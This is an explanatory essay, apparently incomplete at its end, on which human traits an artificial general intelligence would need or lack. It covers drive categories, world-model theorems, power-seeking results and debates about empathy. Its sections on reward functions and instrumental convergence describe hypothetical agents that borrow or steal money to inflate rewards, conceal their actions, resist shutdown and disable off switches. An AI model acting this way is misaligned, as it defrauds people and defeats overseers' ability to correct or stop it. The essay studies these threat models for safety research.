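# Which human traits would any artificial general intelligence have? What intelligence requires and what designers must build in

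## The difference between what intelligence requires and what designers want

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can learn, figure out and do the full range of things that people can. It might share some traits with the human mind because nothing so capable could do without them, and others only if its engineers built them in. For example, would an AGI that can invent a better solar cell also feel sorry for someone in pain?

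Inventing the solar cell takes knowledge of materials, planning, and some readiness to look into a surprising result. It is much less obvious that it takes sympathy, though many people would like it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) discuss this hope in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They report that one of the most common arguments they meet for building it quickly is that a mind that smart would surely have human-like emotions and so would treat people well. They think the hope is misplaced. Whether or not its conclusion is right, the argument tends to confuse what a capable mind needs with what people would like it to have.

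### The basic terms

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives a demanding example of what an AGI could do. The system would write a business plan, found the company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human intervention.

A reward function is the rule that scores how well things are going for a learning agent, and so shapes what it comes to want. For a chess program that learns by trial and error, the rule might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Byrnes (2022, revised January 2026) points out in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* that the same learning algorithm can get very good at chess or Go, depending on its reward and data. It needs a reward to get good at anything. According to Byrnes, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned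 several games by trial and error, would output random moves forever if programmers fixed its reward at zero.

An innate drive, which some researchers call a "primary reward", is a built-in part of an agent's reward function, such as hunger in an animal. Drives differ from the goals that people can put into words. The goal of getting out of debt, for example, develops later from innate drives and what a person has learned about money. Social instincts are the innate drives concerned with other agents, such as those behind compassion, guilt, status-seeking or spite. The drive behind compassion is whatever circuitry makes some acts of kindness feel worth doing for their own sake, and Byrnes warns against expecting one distinct circuit for each English word.

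An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of opening a car door, which people do to get into the car so that they can drive to the shops. A drug that made opening car doors delightful would not help anyone shop for groceries, and it might hinder them if they stood there opening and closing the door.

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and thinks by the same principles as the human brain. A program would count if it started out knowing nothing, built its own model of the world from experience and learned to act under a reward function, which is roughly how Byrnes thinks a child learns. It could count without having any human desires, because the programmers could put any reward function they liked into what Byrnes calls the "reward function slot" in its source code.

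Social understanding is the ability to predict what others think, feel and do, and it does not imply caring about them. A confidence trickster needs a good deal of it. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice without being moved by the answers. An AGI that could do whatever people can do would presumably recognise the pain of the person in the opening question, predict that they will cry out, and know which drug would help, but it is uncertain whether it would mind their pain.

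### Convergent properties and desired properties

A convergent property is one that agents of a stated class end up with, whatever their designers intended, because competence requires or strongly favours it. A desired property is one that designers want an agent to have. Convergence depends on the agents and the tasks they face, while desirability depends on the designers, so a property can be convergent, desired, both or neither.

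| | Designers want it | Designers do not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence requires or strongly favours it | An accurate world model | Resistance to being switched off |
| Competence does not require or favour it | Compassion (disputed) | Fear of spiders |

A world model is what an agent uses internally to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. An AGI with a poor world model would do badly on the solar cell task, and its owners would be dissatisfied. In this case, intelligence requires the same thing that designers want.

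An intelligent machine may try to avoid being switched off, even though most designers would much prefer that it didn't. Whether its goal is to invent solar cells, win chess games or win lawsuits, it can't achieve that goal once it is off. This is the standard illustration of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, without designers having to build them in. Byrnes attributes this tendency to preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because keeping options open takes time to become useful. An agent without such preferences might not resist being switched off at all, but he doubts that it would get much done and expects a less careful competitor to overtake it.

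In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, compassion belongs in the lower left of the grid. Another page of their supplement, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* (2025), traces human kindness to details of biology and ancestry. For instance, it plausibly mattered that people evolved in tribal groups and had only a limited ability to deceive one another. Somebody who believes that empathy comes with understanding could use the same grid but would move compassion up a row.

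A machine that invents solar cells would not need the human fear of spiders, and its designers would have little reason to add it. The same is probably true of spite. This matters for proposals to give machines "human values", because human social instincts include jealousy as well as love.

The grid makes two mistakes easier to spot. The first is concluding that every capable mind must have a trait because it is useful in people, when a different mechanism might serve the same purpose. The second is concluding that AGI will lack a trait because it is not convergent. Designers might build the trait in anyway, just as engineers fit cars with seat belts that the cars don't need in order to run.

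### How strong is the necessity?

Writers on this subject use "must" and "inevitably" for claims of very different strength. We can sort these claims into four grades. This is a working classification, not an established one, and some claims will fall between grades.

The strictest requirements are those that logic places on every agent. For example, if a device reliably does one thing in the cold and another in the warmth, some part of it must be in a different state when it is cold, or it could not respond differently. Because these requirements apply to everything from thermostats to superintelligences, they tend to reveal little about character.

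Intelligence requires more of an agent when time, data or computation is limited. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a textbook problem in which an agent chooses among levers that pay different rewards but doesn't have time to pull them all. With a hundred levers and fifty pulls, it must at some point stop exploring and stick with the best lever it has found. With unlimited pulls and time, it could test every lever as often as it liked. Any competent agent with limited resources therefore needs some way to ration its exploration, but it doesn't need to enjoy novelty or feel bored.

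A weaker claim is that a particular training method strongly favours a trait. An agent that starts with random behaviour in a world where rewards are rare may go a very long time without finding one, and a built-in bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations can help it explore. A method that started the agent with a lot of knowledge might make the bonus unnecessary. Training can also leave an AI with traits that are no longer useful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values elegant use of memory in its code, though it no longer has a reason to, because the preference once served some other goal and gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network during training) fixed it in place.

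The weakest reason to think intelligence requires a trait is that the trait has been common so far. Before there were chess programs, every strong chess player could enjoy winning, and an observer in 1900 could easily have taken the enjoyment for part of the skill. Stockfish, a chess program that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, plays better than the best humans without being happy or sad about it. Humans are the only known example of human-level general intelligence, so many of its supposed requirements may also turn out to be unnecessary.

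A claim that a trait is necessary therefore means little unless it specifies which agents it covers. For example, "An AGI must be curious" is false if extended to all agents, because a thermostat isn't curious. Agents that face an unfamiliar world with limited resources do need some way to decide what is worth finding out, though this may not resemble human curiosity. A built-in curiosity drive seems quite plausible for agents that begin knowing nothing and learn by reward, but the case for one would need a separate argument for a system that starts from a library of human writing.

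### Byrnes's three categories of innate drive

Byrnes applies a similar distinction to brain-like AGI. He divides the brain into a large Learning Subsystem, which acquires its content within a lifetime, and a small Steering Subsystem, which holds the innate drives and sends rewards to the rest. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account, describes the theory's details as far from validated. The sorting of drives does not depend on all of those details, because it only separates what a programmer would have to put into the reward function from what a programmer might put there anyway.

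Category A contains the drives that general intelligence needs. Byrnes suggests curiosity, a drive to attend to certain things such as people, language and technology, and some signals that help set up the learning system's architecture, but he puts a question mark after each. He argues that a system needs an innate drive for curiosity early in training, before it has learned that looking into surprises is a good way to invent things. An AGI that already understands the world and is working on a solar cell would have learned this from experience, so it would not need the innate drive. Byrnes thinks that programmers could probably turn the drive off later.

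Byrnes adds the attention drive because curiosity alone has no direction. A purely curious system might ignore the physical universe and forever run Rule 110, a simple computer program that generates endlessly intricate patterns. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and never study people. A brainstem mechanism seems to draw newborns' attention to faces and speech, and he expects AGI to need something similar. This would not be hard to build. For language, a reasonably accurate classifier that tells speech from other sounds would be enough.

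Yudkowsky and Soares deny that curiosity is convergent. They argue that any capable mind must estimate the value of information, meaning how useful it would be to find something out, and that these estimates can cover hunches. A mind without any feeling of curiosity could observe that strange squawking from the bathroom is usually worth investigating, that a discoloured patch of ground is worth a look only if looking takes little effort, and that a hand still attached to its wrist in the morning isn't worth one. It could then investigate accordingly and improve its policy based on the results. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most likely way for a superintelligence to decide what to investigate, though not a guaranteed one.

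The two positions are closer than they look. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a mature superintelligence, and Byrnes agrees that a mature system could treat curiosity as only a means to other goals. The remaining disagreement is about the early period. Estimating the value of information requires some prior idea of what it might be useful for, and a system that starts from nothing doesn't have one. Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about such systems, but it doesn't support the idea that the finished AGI would take human-like delight in discovery.

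Category B contains all the other ordinary human traits, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, the fear of spiders and the social instincts. Byrnes finds it very hard to believe that any aspect of the social instincts is essential for general intelligence. People whose social instincts differ greatly from the usual pattern can still be highly intelligent, and he says that if an AI could do everything a high-functioning sociopath can do, he would call it AGI without hesitation.

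Byrnes also argues that ethical motives come from social instincts. Suppose somebody says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and answers each "why?" by insisting that your ears should have pebbles in them. These answers can't move you unless they eventually appeal to something you already find motivating in itself. For ethics, Byrnes holds, the social instincts provide that motivation. An agent without any such drive might still behave well to win allies, but it would have no motive to continue once the allies stopped being useful.

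The border between A and B is not sharp. A drive to attend to people concerns other agents, so under a broad definition it is already a social instinct, though Byrnes lists it under A. But it produces only interest, which is compatible with almost any attitude towards people, just as a cat can be interested in mice without caring about their welfare. If intelligence does need a few drives of this sort, they would help an AGI acquire social understanding but would not determine whether it was compassionate.

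Category C contains every other drive that a programmer might invent, most of them unlike anything in any animal. Byrnes's examples include a drive to invent a better solar cell and a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, though nobody knows how to write the second. He works through the example of a drive to raise a company's bank balance. He says that a machine-learning researcher asked to build an AI that does this by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) would be sure to include the bank balance in the reward function.

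A simple version of that rule would set each day's reward equal to the change in the balance:

reward today = balance today − balance yesterday

On a day when the company sells $10,000 worth of goods, the reward is 10,000. A system of modest ability can raise its reward only by methods its programmers had in mind, such as setting better prices, so the rule appears to work. As the system grows more capable, it discovers that it can take out a $1 million loan. The reward that day is 1,000,000, although the company owes all the money and is no richer. Repayment would bring a reward of −1,000,000, which gives the system a reason to put it off. Breaking into the bank's website would also raise the reward, because the formula counts earned, borrowed and stolen money the same way.

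Byrnes expects such a drive to succeed for a while and then fail catastrophically, once the AI is competent enough to find strategies like borrowing and hacking. Anyone who might correct the accounts or shut the system down could prevent future rewards, so the drive also gives the system instrumental reasons to keep running and to conceal what it is doing. The drive that the programmers invented thus produces a convergent property that they never asked for. Byrnes thinks that some companies would deploy a drive this crude. He adds that even careful programmers would face the difficulty, because nobody yet knows how to write any innate drive that would reliably keep an AGI under control.

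He concludes that AGI will have the drives in A, will lack those in B by default, and will probably have some from C. The claim about A is true by definition, since A contains whatever AGI needs, but it is uncertain which drives belong there. The claim about B combines his view that AGI doesn't need social instincts with a forecast about researchers. He expects them to work out how the brain learns, add the drives in A, and leave altruism until AGI is already running, because that is the most direct path. To give a machine social instincts, somebody would have to discover exactly how they work and then persuade developers to include them. The claim about C is also a forecast, based on the habits of a field that rewards impressive results. If those habits changed, both forecasts could fail, but his view of what intelligence requires would be unaffected.

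The categories do not sort drives into good and bad. B includes jealousy as well as compassion, and Byrnes would not be surprised if C included drives that are very good for safety. He says the inventor of solar cells would investigate surprises and could probably tell when somebody was in pain, but would feel sorry for them only if its programmers had worked out how to make it do so.

An AI can also pick up human traits from human-made data. Large language models, whose abilities Byrnes attributes overwhelmingly to imitation learning, can therefore show a human-like trait even if competence did not require it and no programmer wrote it into a reward function.

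## Formal results: what can be proved about every capable agent

Some claims about capable agents have proofs. A theorem has to state which agents it covers, so it is more precise than most claims about what a mind "must" have, but its assumptions may not fit the machines that people build. Theorists have concentrated on whether capable agents would all have an accurate world model and whether they would all tend to gain power and stay in operation. The case for the world model is much stronger.

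### Why capable agents need world models

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that the theorem establishes much less, only that some best controller follows a fixed rule from states to actions. That rule could be as trivial as doing the same thing in every state.

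Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove a result closer to the popular version. It concerns causal models, which represent what influences what. Rain tends to follow a falling barometer, but an agent needs a causal model to know that pushing the needle down won't bring rain.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision using whatever it can observe, and whose score depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Someone then alters the environment, for example by fixing one of its variables, and tells the agent what changed but gives it no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt assume that some such changes would alter the best decision. They prove that if the agent still chooses optimally after every such change, an observer could use its choices alone to work out the causal structure of everything that affects its score, along with the probabilities.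 The only exceptions are environments whose numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor gets a point for each correct guess about whether a patient has an infection, and hears that a drug has cured a fraction q of the patients, chosen at random. If a proportion p had the infection before, (1 − q)p have it now. A doctor who knows this will switch from guessing "infected" to guessing "healthy" when (1 − q)p falls to one half. An observer who sees the switch at q = 37.5% can calculate that p is 80%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Similar tests on the other variables show how they affect one another.

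Real agents fall short of the best possible score by an amount called regret. When regret is small, the observer recovers an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after such changes, and it could use the same model to pursue any other objective in that environment.

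This is a demanding condition, because the agent must cope with changes to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can cope with fewer changes to have less complete models. The theorem also does not cover decisions that affect the score by changing the environment, such as a doctor's choice of treatment, though it does cover diagnosis. Richens and Everitt think they could extend it to such decisions.

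Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the world. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which it can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Two numbers describe its competence, the depth n and the failure rate δ. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

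Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices determine P to within

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When P is one half, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that handles goals of 51 steps. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if it does so on goals of up to 501 steps. An agent that can pursue very long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it usually fails.

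An observer could extract the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an agent will pull a lever ten times, and the observer lets it aim for either at most r payouts or more than r. If each goal requires a different opening action, the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent will choose "more than r" when r is 0 and "at most r" when r is 10. If the lever pays out 70% of the time, a perfect agent will switch at r = 7, so the observer learns that the probability is close to 0.7. More pulls give a sharper estimate. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, so its choices only narrow the probability to a range. The method works even if the agent reports no beliefs and was never trained to make predictions.

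Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed immediately, but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices. Even a far-sighted agent may be ignorant of rare events. The theorem establishes only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues also say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn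 about things it cannot see. For real environments, which may offer no easy way to start again after a mistake, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) claims only that generalist agents "may benefit" from learning predictive world models.

These results still support a convergent property about as well as anyone could hope. They also suggest that social understanding is convergent wherever people affect the outcome. The 2024 theorem covers variables the agent can't observe directly, such as a patient's disease, and a person's beliefs and wishes could be such variables. An AGI that could adapt to any change in a hospital or a market would need some model of how the people there think.

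### The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

A world model doesn't determine what an agent wants. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (a goal the agent pursues for its own sake). A superintelligence might want to cure diseases or to cover the planet with solar cells. If the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, contrary to arguments that empathy follows from modelling others. A kind superintelligence could still be likely, because the thesis is only about what is possible.

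Bostrom combined this with instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for in 2008. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes self-preservation, preserving one's current goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. If he is right, we can predict some of what an AGI will do without knowing its final goals.

In a small example, a robot stands at a fork. Turning left takes it to the garage, where it must stay, and turning right takes it to a corridor, from which it can settle in either the kitchen or the garden. The garage, kitchen and garden each carry a reward, and the robot goes wherever the reward is highest. We don't know the rewards, so we treat them as independent draws from one continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

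Each place is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The garage is best with probability 1/3, so turning right is best with probability 2/3. If the corridor led to k rooms, the probability would be k/(k + 1), or 99% for 99 rooms. These results are the same whether the distribution is flat or bell-shaped. If the garage is where somebody switches the robot off, most robots of this kind will avoid it even with no fear of death.

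The 2/3 comes from the assumption about rewards, however, and other assumptions give other answers:

| How the rewards arise | Chance that turning right is best |
|---|---|
| All three independently from the same distribution | 2/3 |
| The same, but the kitchen and garden always have equal rewards | 1/2 |
| Garage evenly spread from 0 to 1, kitchen and garden each from 0 to 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Designers reward only the garage | 0 |

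When the garage has the wider range, its reward is above 1/2 half the time, and it is then the highest of the three. The rest of the time, the three places are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the garage has it one time in three. The total probability that the garage has the highest reward is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which reverses the original result. Anyone who wanted a robot that parks itself would try to write a reward function like the one in the last row.

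### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of the example for agents that behave optimally in environments with a finite number of states. To avoid relying on one distribution, the paper shuffles a reward function, assigning the same rewards to different states. If the garage has a reward of 3, the kitchen 2 and the garden 1, there are six ways to arrange these rewards, and turning right is best in four of them. The paper's claim that "most" reward functions favour an action refers to a count like this one.

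The proof pairs each arrangement that favours left with one that favours right. When the garage is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes turning right best. So at least as many arrangements favour right as left, and in this case right has two more. The same argument works whenever the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it as the best an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a free choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3. This 2/3 is an average reward, and it equals the earlier probability only because the rewards are spread evenly. Seeking power in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest,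 for instance, that optimal agents would tend not to smash a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options.

The pairing argument guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this minimum to three-quarters for a small environment in which the agent can avoid shutdown and settle in any of three other places, as k/(k + 1) suggests. In the video game Pac-Man, where the agent has thousands of ways to go on living, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best choice.

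As with world models, the result depends on foresight. If a robot cared only about its next step, the rooms beyond the corridor would give it no reason to turn right. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments and that most real tasks are only partly observable. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture, and do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

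### How much do the counts predict?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people who worry about power-seeking AI fail to distinguish three claims: that power helps agents achieve many different goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he had no chance of getting caught, because he also cares about other things, including the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nations, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor.

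Both examples rely on restraints that an AGI might lack. If Steven Byrnes is right that ethical motives come from social instincts, nobody yet knows how to build an AGI with Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank. Thorstad answers that language models already understand morality well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of social understanding, but much weaker evidence about what such a system would do when it had the power to act.

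Thorstad's objection to the counting itself is harder to answer. Suppose engineers replace the garage with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the robot can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give engineers an easy way to keep robots out of trouble. But a sophisticated agent seems more likely to regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and so is the fact that shutdown is a single state. Likewise, in the second row of the table, two rooms that always have equal rewards count as one.

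He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Defenders could reply that training is imprecise, so an agent with safe values was lucky not to end up with dangerous ones. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to read the argument but finds it hard to assess. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to write one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

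A better reply may be to drop the counting argument and rely on the simpler point that an inventor can't make solar cells once it is off. It can't make them while counting sheep in Dreamland either. Agents with such goals therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown while they still have work to do, but this doesn't establish that they would try to take control of everything.

Other philosophers have found mixed support for Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from randomly selected desires and finds that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options but doubts that this favours disempowering humans, because a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options.

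In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that the idea may not predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, a well-stocked laboratory gives a chemist more power than a seat in parliament would, while the reverse is true for a reformer. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because controlling everything gives an agent more power than any alternative, whatever it wants.

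Even goal preservation, which seems the safest item on the list, is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require it. An agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because by then it no longer has it. One reply, quoted in the online discussion of the paper, is that people may well build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values. Such an AI would count a change of values as a loss before it happened. The reply seems right about such agents, but it means that goal preservation depends on what they care about and not on rationality alone.

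In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin grants that intelligent agents could have any goals and asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. It might mean making success more probable or fitting the goal in some other way. He argues that neither view adequately supports dangerous instrumental convergence.

### Does intelligence bring a will to dominate?

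The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting a human urge onto machines. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, argued in 2019 that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals that competed for rank and that intelligence alone does not produce it. An AI has no such ancestry, so they think it would lack this drive, a social instinct in the previous section's terms, unless somebody built it in.

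The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that an AI doesn't need the instinct, because even a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has an instrumental reason to stop people from switching it off. Turner and colleagues address this dispute directly. In their theorems, the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the environment, and the agents have no drives beyond their reward function.

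The two sides are mostly talking about different things, since LeCun and Zador are describing a motive and Russell is describing behaviour that can arise without it. Suppose two robots disable their off switches, one because it has a drive to be in charge and the other because it only wants to deliver the coffee. We could tell them apart by having somebody else bring the coffee. The coffee robot would then have no reason to resist being switched off, but the domineering robot would still resist.

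The same behaviour can therefore come from a social instinct or from ordinary planning, and in people it often comes from both. LeCun and Zador are probably right that an AGI would not take pleasure in high status unless its training or design made it do so. But leaving out the instinct removes only one of the two sources. How much planning contributes depends on the AGI's goals and on whether control over people would help achieve them.

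### What the results imply about social instincts

Some writers think general intelligence requires far more than a world model. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes 23 constraints, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include causal reasoning and curiosity, but also social intelligence, emotion and the ability to form one's own goals. A property belongs on the list only if a system without it could not acquire skills in some significant class of domains.

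Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, offers a conceptual argument without proofs and acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Bakshi fully examines only six of the 23 constraints, including causal reasoning, which the theorems support most directly. The other seventeen, which include curiosity, social intelligence, emotion and forming goals, are candidates for further study. So even on Bakshi's account, the case that AGI needs emotions is unfinished.

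Richens and colleagues give a reason to doubt that human thinking needed other minds to evolve. In their proof, an agent on its own makes simple navigation choices. If mistakes were fatal, it would have to get these choices right without practice, and for that it would need a world model. They think this model could then support causal reasoning, imagination and social cognition. This doesn't show how human intelligence actually arose, but it weakens the argument that every intelligent agent needs social intelligence because human thinking evolved where survival depended on modelling other minds.

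Bakshi also leaves open whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tasks in one set of tests, but other researchers found that performance fell considerably when they reworded the questions to make them harder to recognise. The tests measure only social understanding.

Agents with no social instincts can have instrumental reasons to cooperate. An AGI that depends on a supplier for materials does better if the supplier stays in business, and it may keep its promises so that others will go on dealing with it.

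None of the theorems implies that an agent has a reason to care about anyone for their own sake. In the world-model results, goals come from outside the agent, which could use the same knowledge of what hurts people to care for them or to torture them. Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires would help to preserve either compassion or spite in an agent that already had it.

The counting argument doesn't favour compassion either. Suppose two outcomes offer the agent the same options, but somebody is well in one and in pain in the other. Swapping the two rewards turns every reward function that favours the person's being well into one that favours the pain, so equal numbers favour each outcome. More reward functions favour health only if a healthy person gives the agent more options, perhaps by working for it. An agent that looked after people for that reason would have no reason to look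 after anyone who couldn't work.

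## Arguments that empathy and emotion come with intelligence, and the replies

Some people expect empathy to come with intelligence, so that an AGI would look after people even when they were no longer useful to it. They usually argue from what a mind has to do rather than from theorems. A mind has to react quickly, learn from other people, predict them and live alongside them, and they argue that any mind that does these things will have emotion or empathy.

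### Emotions as interruptions

*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) makes the oldest of these arguments, which has little to do with other people. It describes emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. A real or imagined violation of one motive can disturb what the agent is doing to serve another. For example, a parent who hears a child scream while writing a letter may be unable to go on writing, even after finding that the child is fine.

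They argue that an intelligent robot will have several motives and incomplete knowledge, and that some events will happen faster than it can think them through. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) is based on the same conditions. Under these conditions, the robot needs a quick way to interrupt itself when something urgent comes up. A quick mechanism can't consider each case carefully, so it will sometimes interrupt for no good reason, or keep interrupting when there is nothing left to do. A robot in that situation is in something like an emotional state. Sloman (1990) still held that emotions may emerge in this way from what a system needs to survive in the real world.

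Suppose a delivery robot takes 20 seconds to plan a new route, and a reversing van will hit it in two seconds. A crude detector that halts the robot whenever something large approaches would save it. But a detector that is too sensitive will stop the robot for every passing bus and keep it from delivering its parcels, while one that is not sensitive enough will let the van crush it. No setting works every time, because judging each case correctly would take the 20 seconds of thought that the detector is there to avoid.

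A robot with unlimited knowledge and computing power would not need the detector, but every real AGI will have limits, so this is a good argument that AGI will need interruptions. Whether it will need emotions depends on what the word means. Sloman himself later complained that if "emotion" covers all goals and preferences, it is trivial that intelligence requires emotions. If it means states in which one part of a mind disrupts another, intelligence doesn't require them, and they can get in the way of sensible decisions. On this view, intelligence needs the interrupt mechanism, and emotion is a side effect. Adams and Burbeck, two IBM researchers, disagree and treat emotion as a component of the system. But designers put components in, so their view gives even less support to the idea that emotions would appear without being built in.

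In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, recalled reading about a man whose brain damage left him without emotions. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece, for instance, can tell that the move was a mistake before the game ends. He also says that an agent without a value function could do all the same things, only more slowly. So a value function, too, is a requirement for agents with limited time. The argument also rests on one case that he was recalling from memory, and the injury may have removed more than emotion.

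Neither the robot nor the patient gives us a reason to expect social emotions. The delivery robot would stop for a scream only if the scream was relevant to one of its motives, perhaps because an accident would delay the delivery. Even guilt depends on what the agent already wanted, though it might seem a likely by-product of a mind that keeps interrupting itself. A robot that had broken a promise might be unable to work because it kept thinking about the promise, but only if it cared about keeping promises. Sloman and Croucher explain how a motive can take hold of a mind, but they do not show that any of its motives will concern other people.

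### Learning from other people

In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues suggested that an AGI modelled on the brain might need drives that promote social interaction. They reasoned that much of human intelligence comes from other people, who pass on their language and knowledge. A young learner can benefit only if it spends time with people and pays attention to them, and it will do this only if its reward function motivates it to. By this reasoning, a brain-like AGI without such drives would never develop properly. They also hoped the same drives could help make the AGI friendly.

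Park (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a sensible definition of human-level intelligence as the ability to learn from other people's experiences through language. If you hear that cola is a black, sparkling drink that tastes good, you should become as willing to drink it as if you had tried it yourself. Learning only from your own experience can be fatal, as it would be for a rabbit that tried out various responses to its first wolf. Park points out that a child who grows up in the jungle without other humans will not acquire language, and neither will an animal cub that people raise like a baby, so the learner needs both the right surroundings and the right capacities.

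Park is building a simulated home in which a mother character feeds a baby agent and talks to it through the equivalent of its first year. The simulation gives no rewards, so programmers have to write the baby's reward system, which might reward it when its stomach sensors register food. A baby that wants milk and learns that its mother brings milk has a reason to pay attention to her, so it could learn to talk without caring whether she was in pain.

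It is doubtful that an AI that needs people's knowledge also needs a special drive for their company. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and AI, argues that babies hear so much speech that any competent learning system in their position would learn to model it. In his view, an innate speech detector could speed this up but can't be necessary. Steven Byrnes would add a drive to attend to people, but an AI could have that drive and still be indifferent to them. A drive for company is stronger, but it doesn't amount to compassion either, since many people enjoy having an audience without caring about its troubles.

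One of Jilk's co-authors has since given up relying on this approach to make AGI safe, for two reasons. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so an AGI probably won't have them. And people with these instincts are not reliably good outside a society that restrains them. Many of those who took part in genocide and slavery had ordinary social instincts. Some persuaded themselves that the victims weren't really human or had started the conflict, and others feared for their own families if they stopped going along. The second reason undermines the hope that a mind with social drives would be safe, but it doesn't settle whether a mind needs those drives to develop.

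### One circuit for self and others

Sutskever argues for empathy more directly. He told Patel that human empathy for animals emerges because people model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, since that is most efficient. He expects advanced AI to be sentient, so he thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans.

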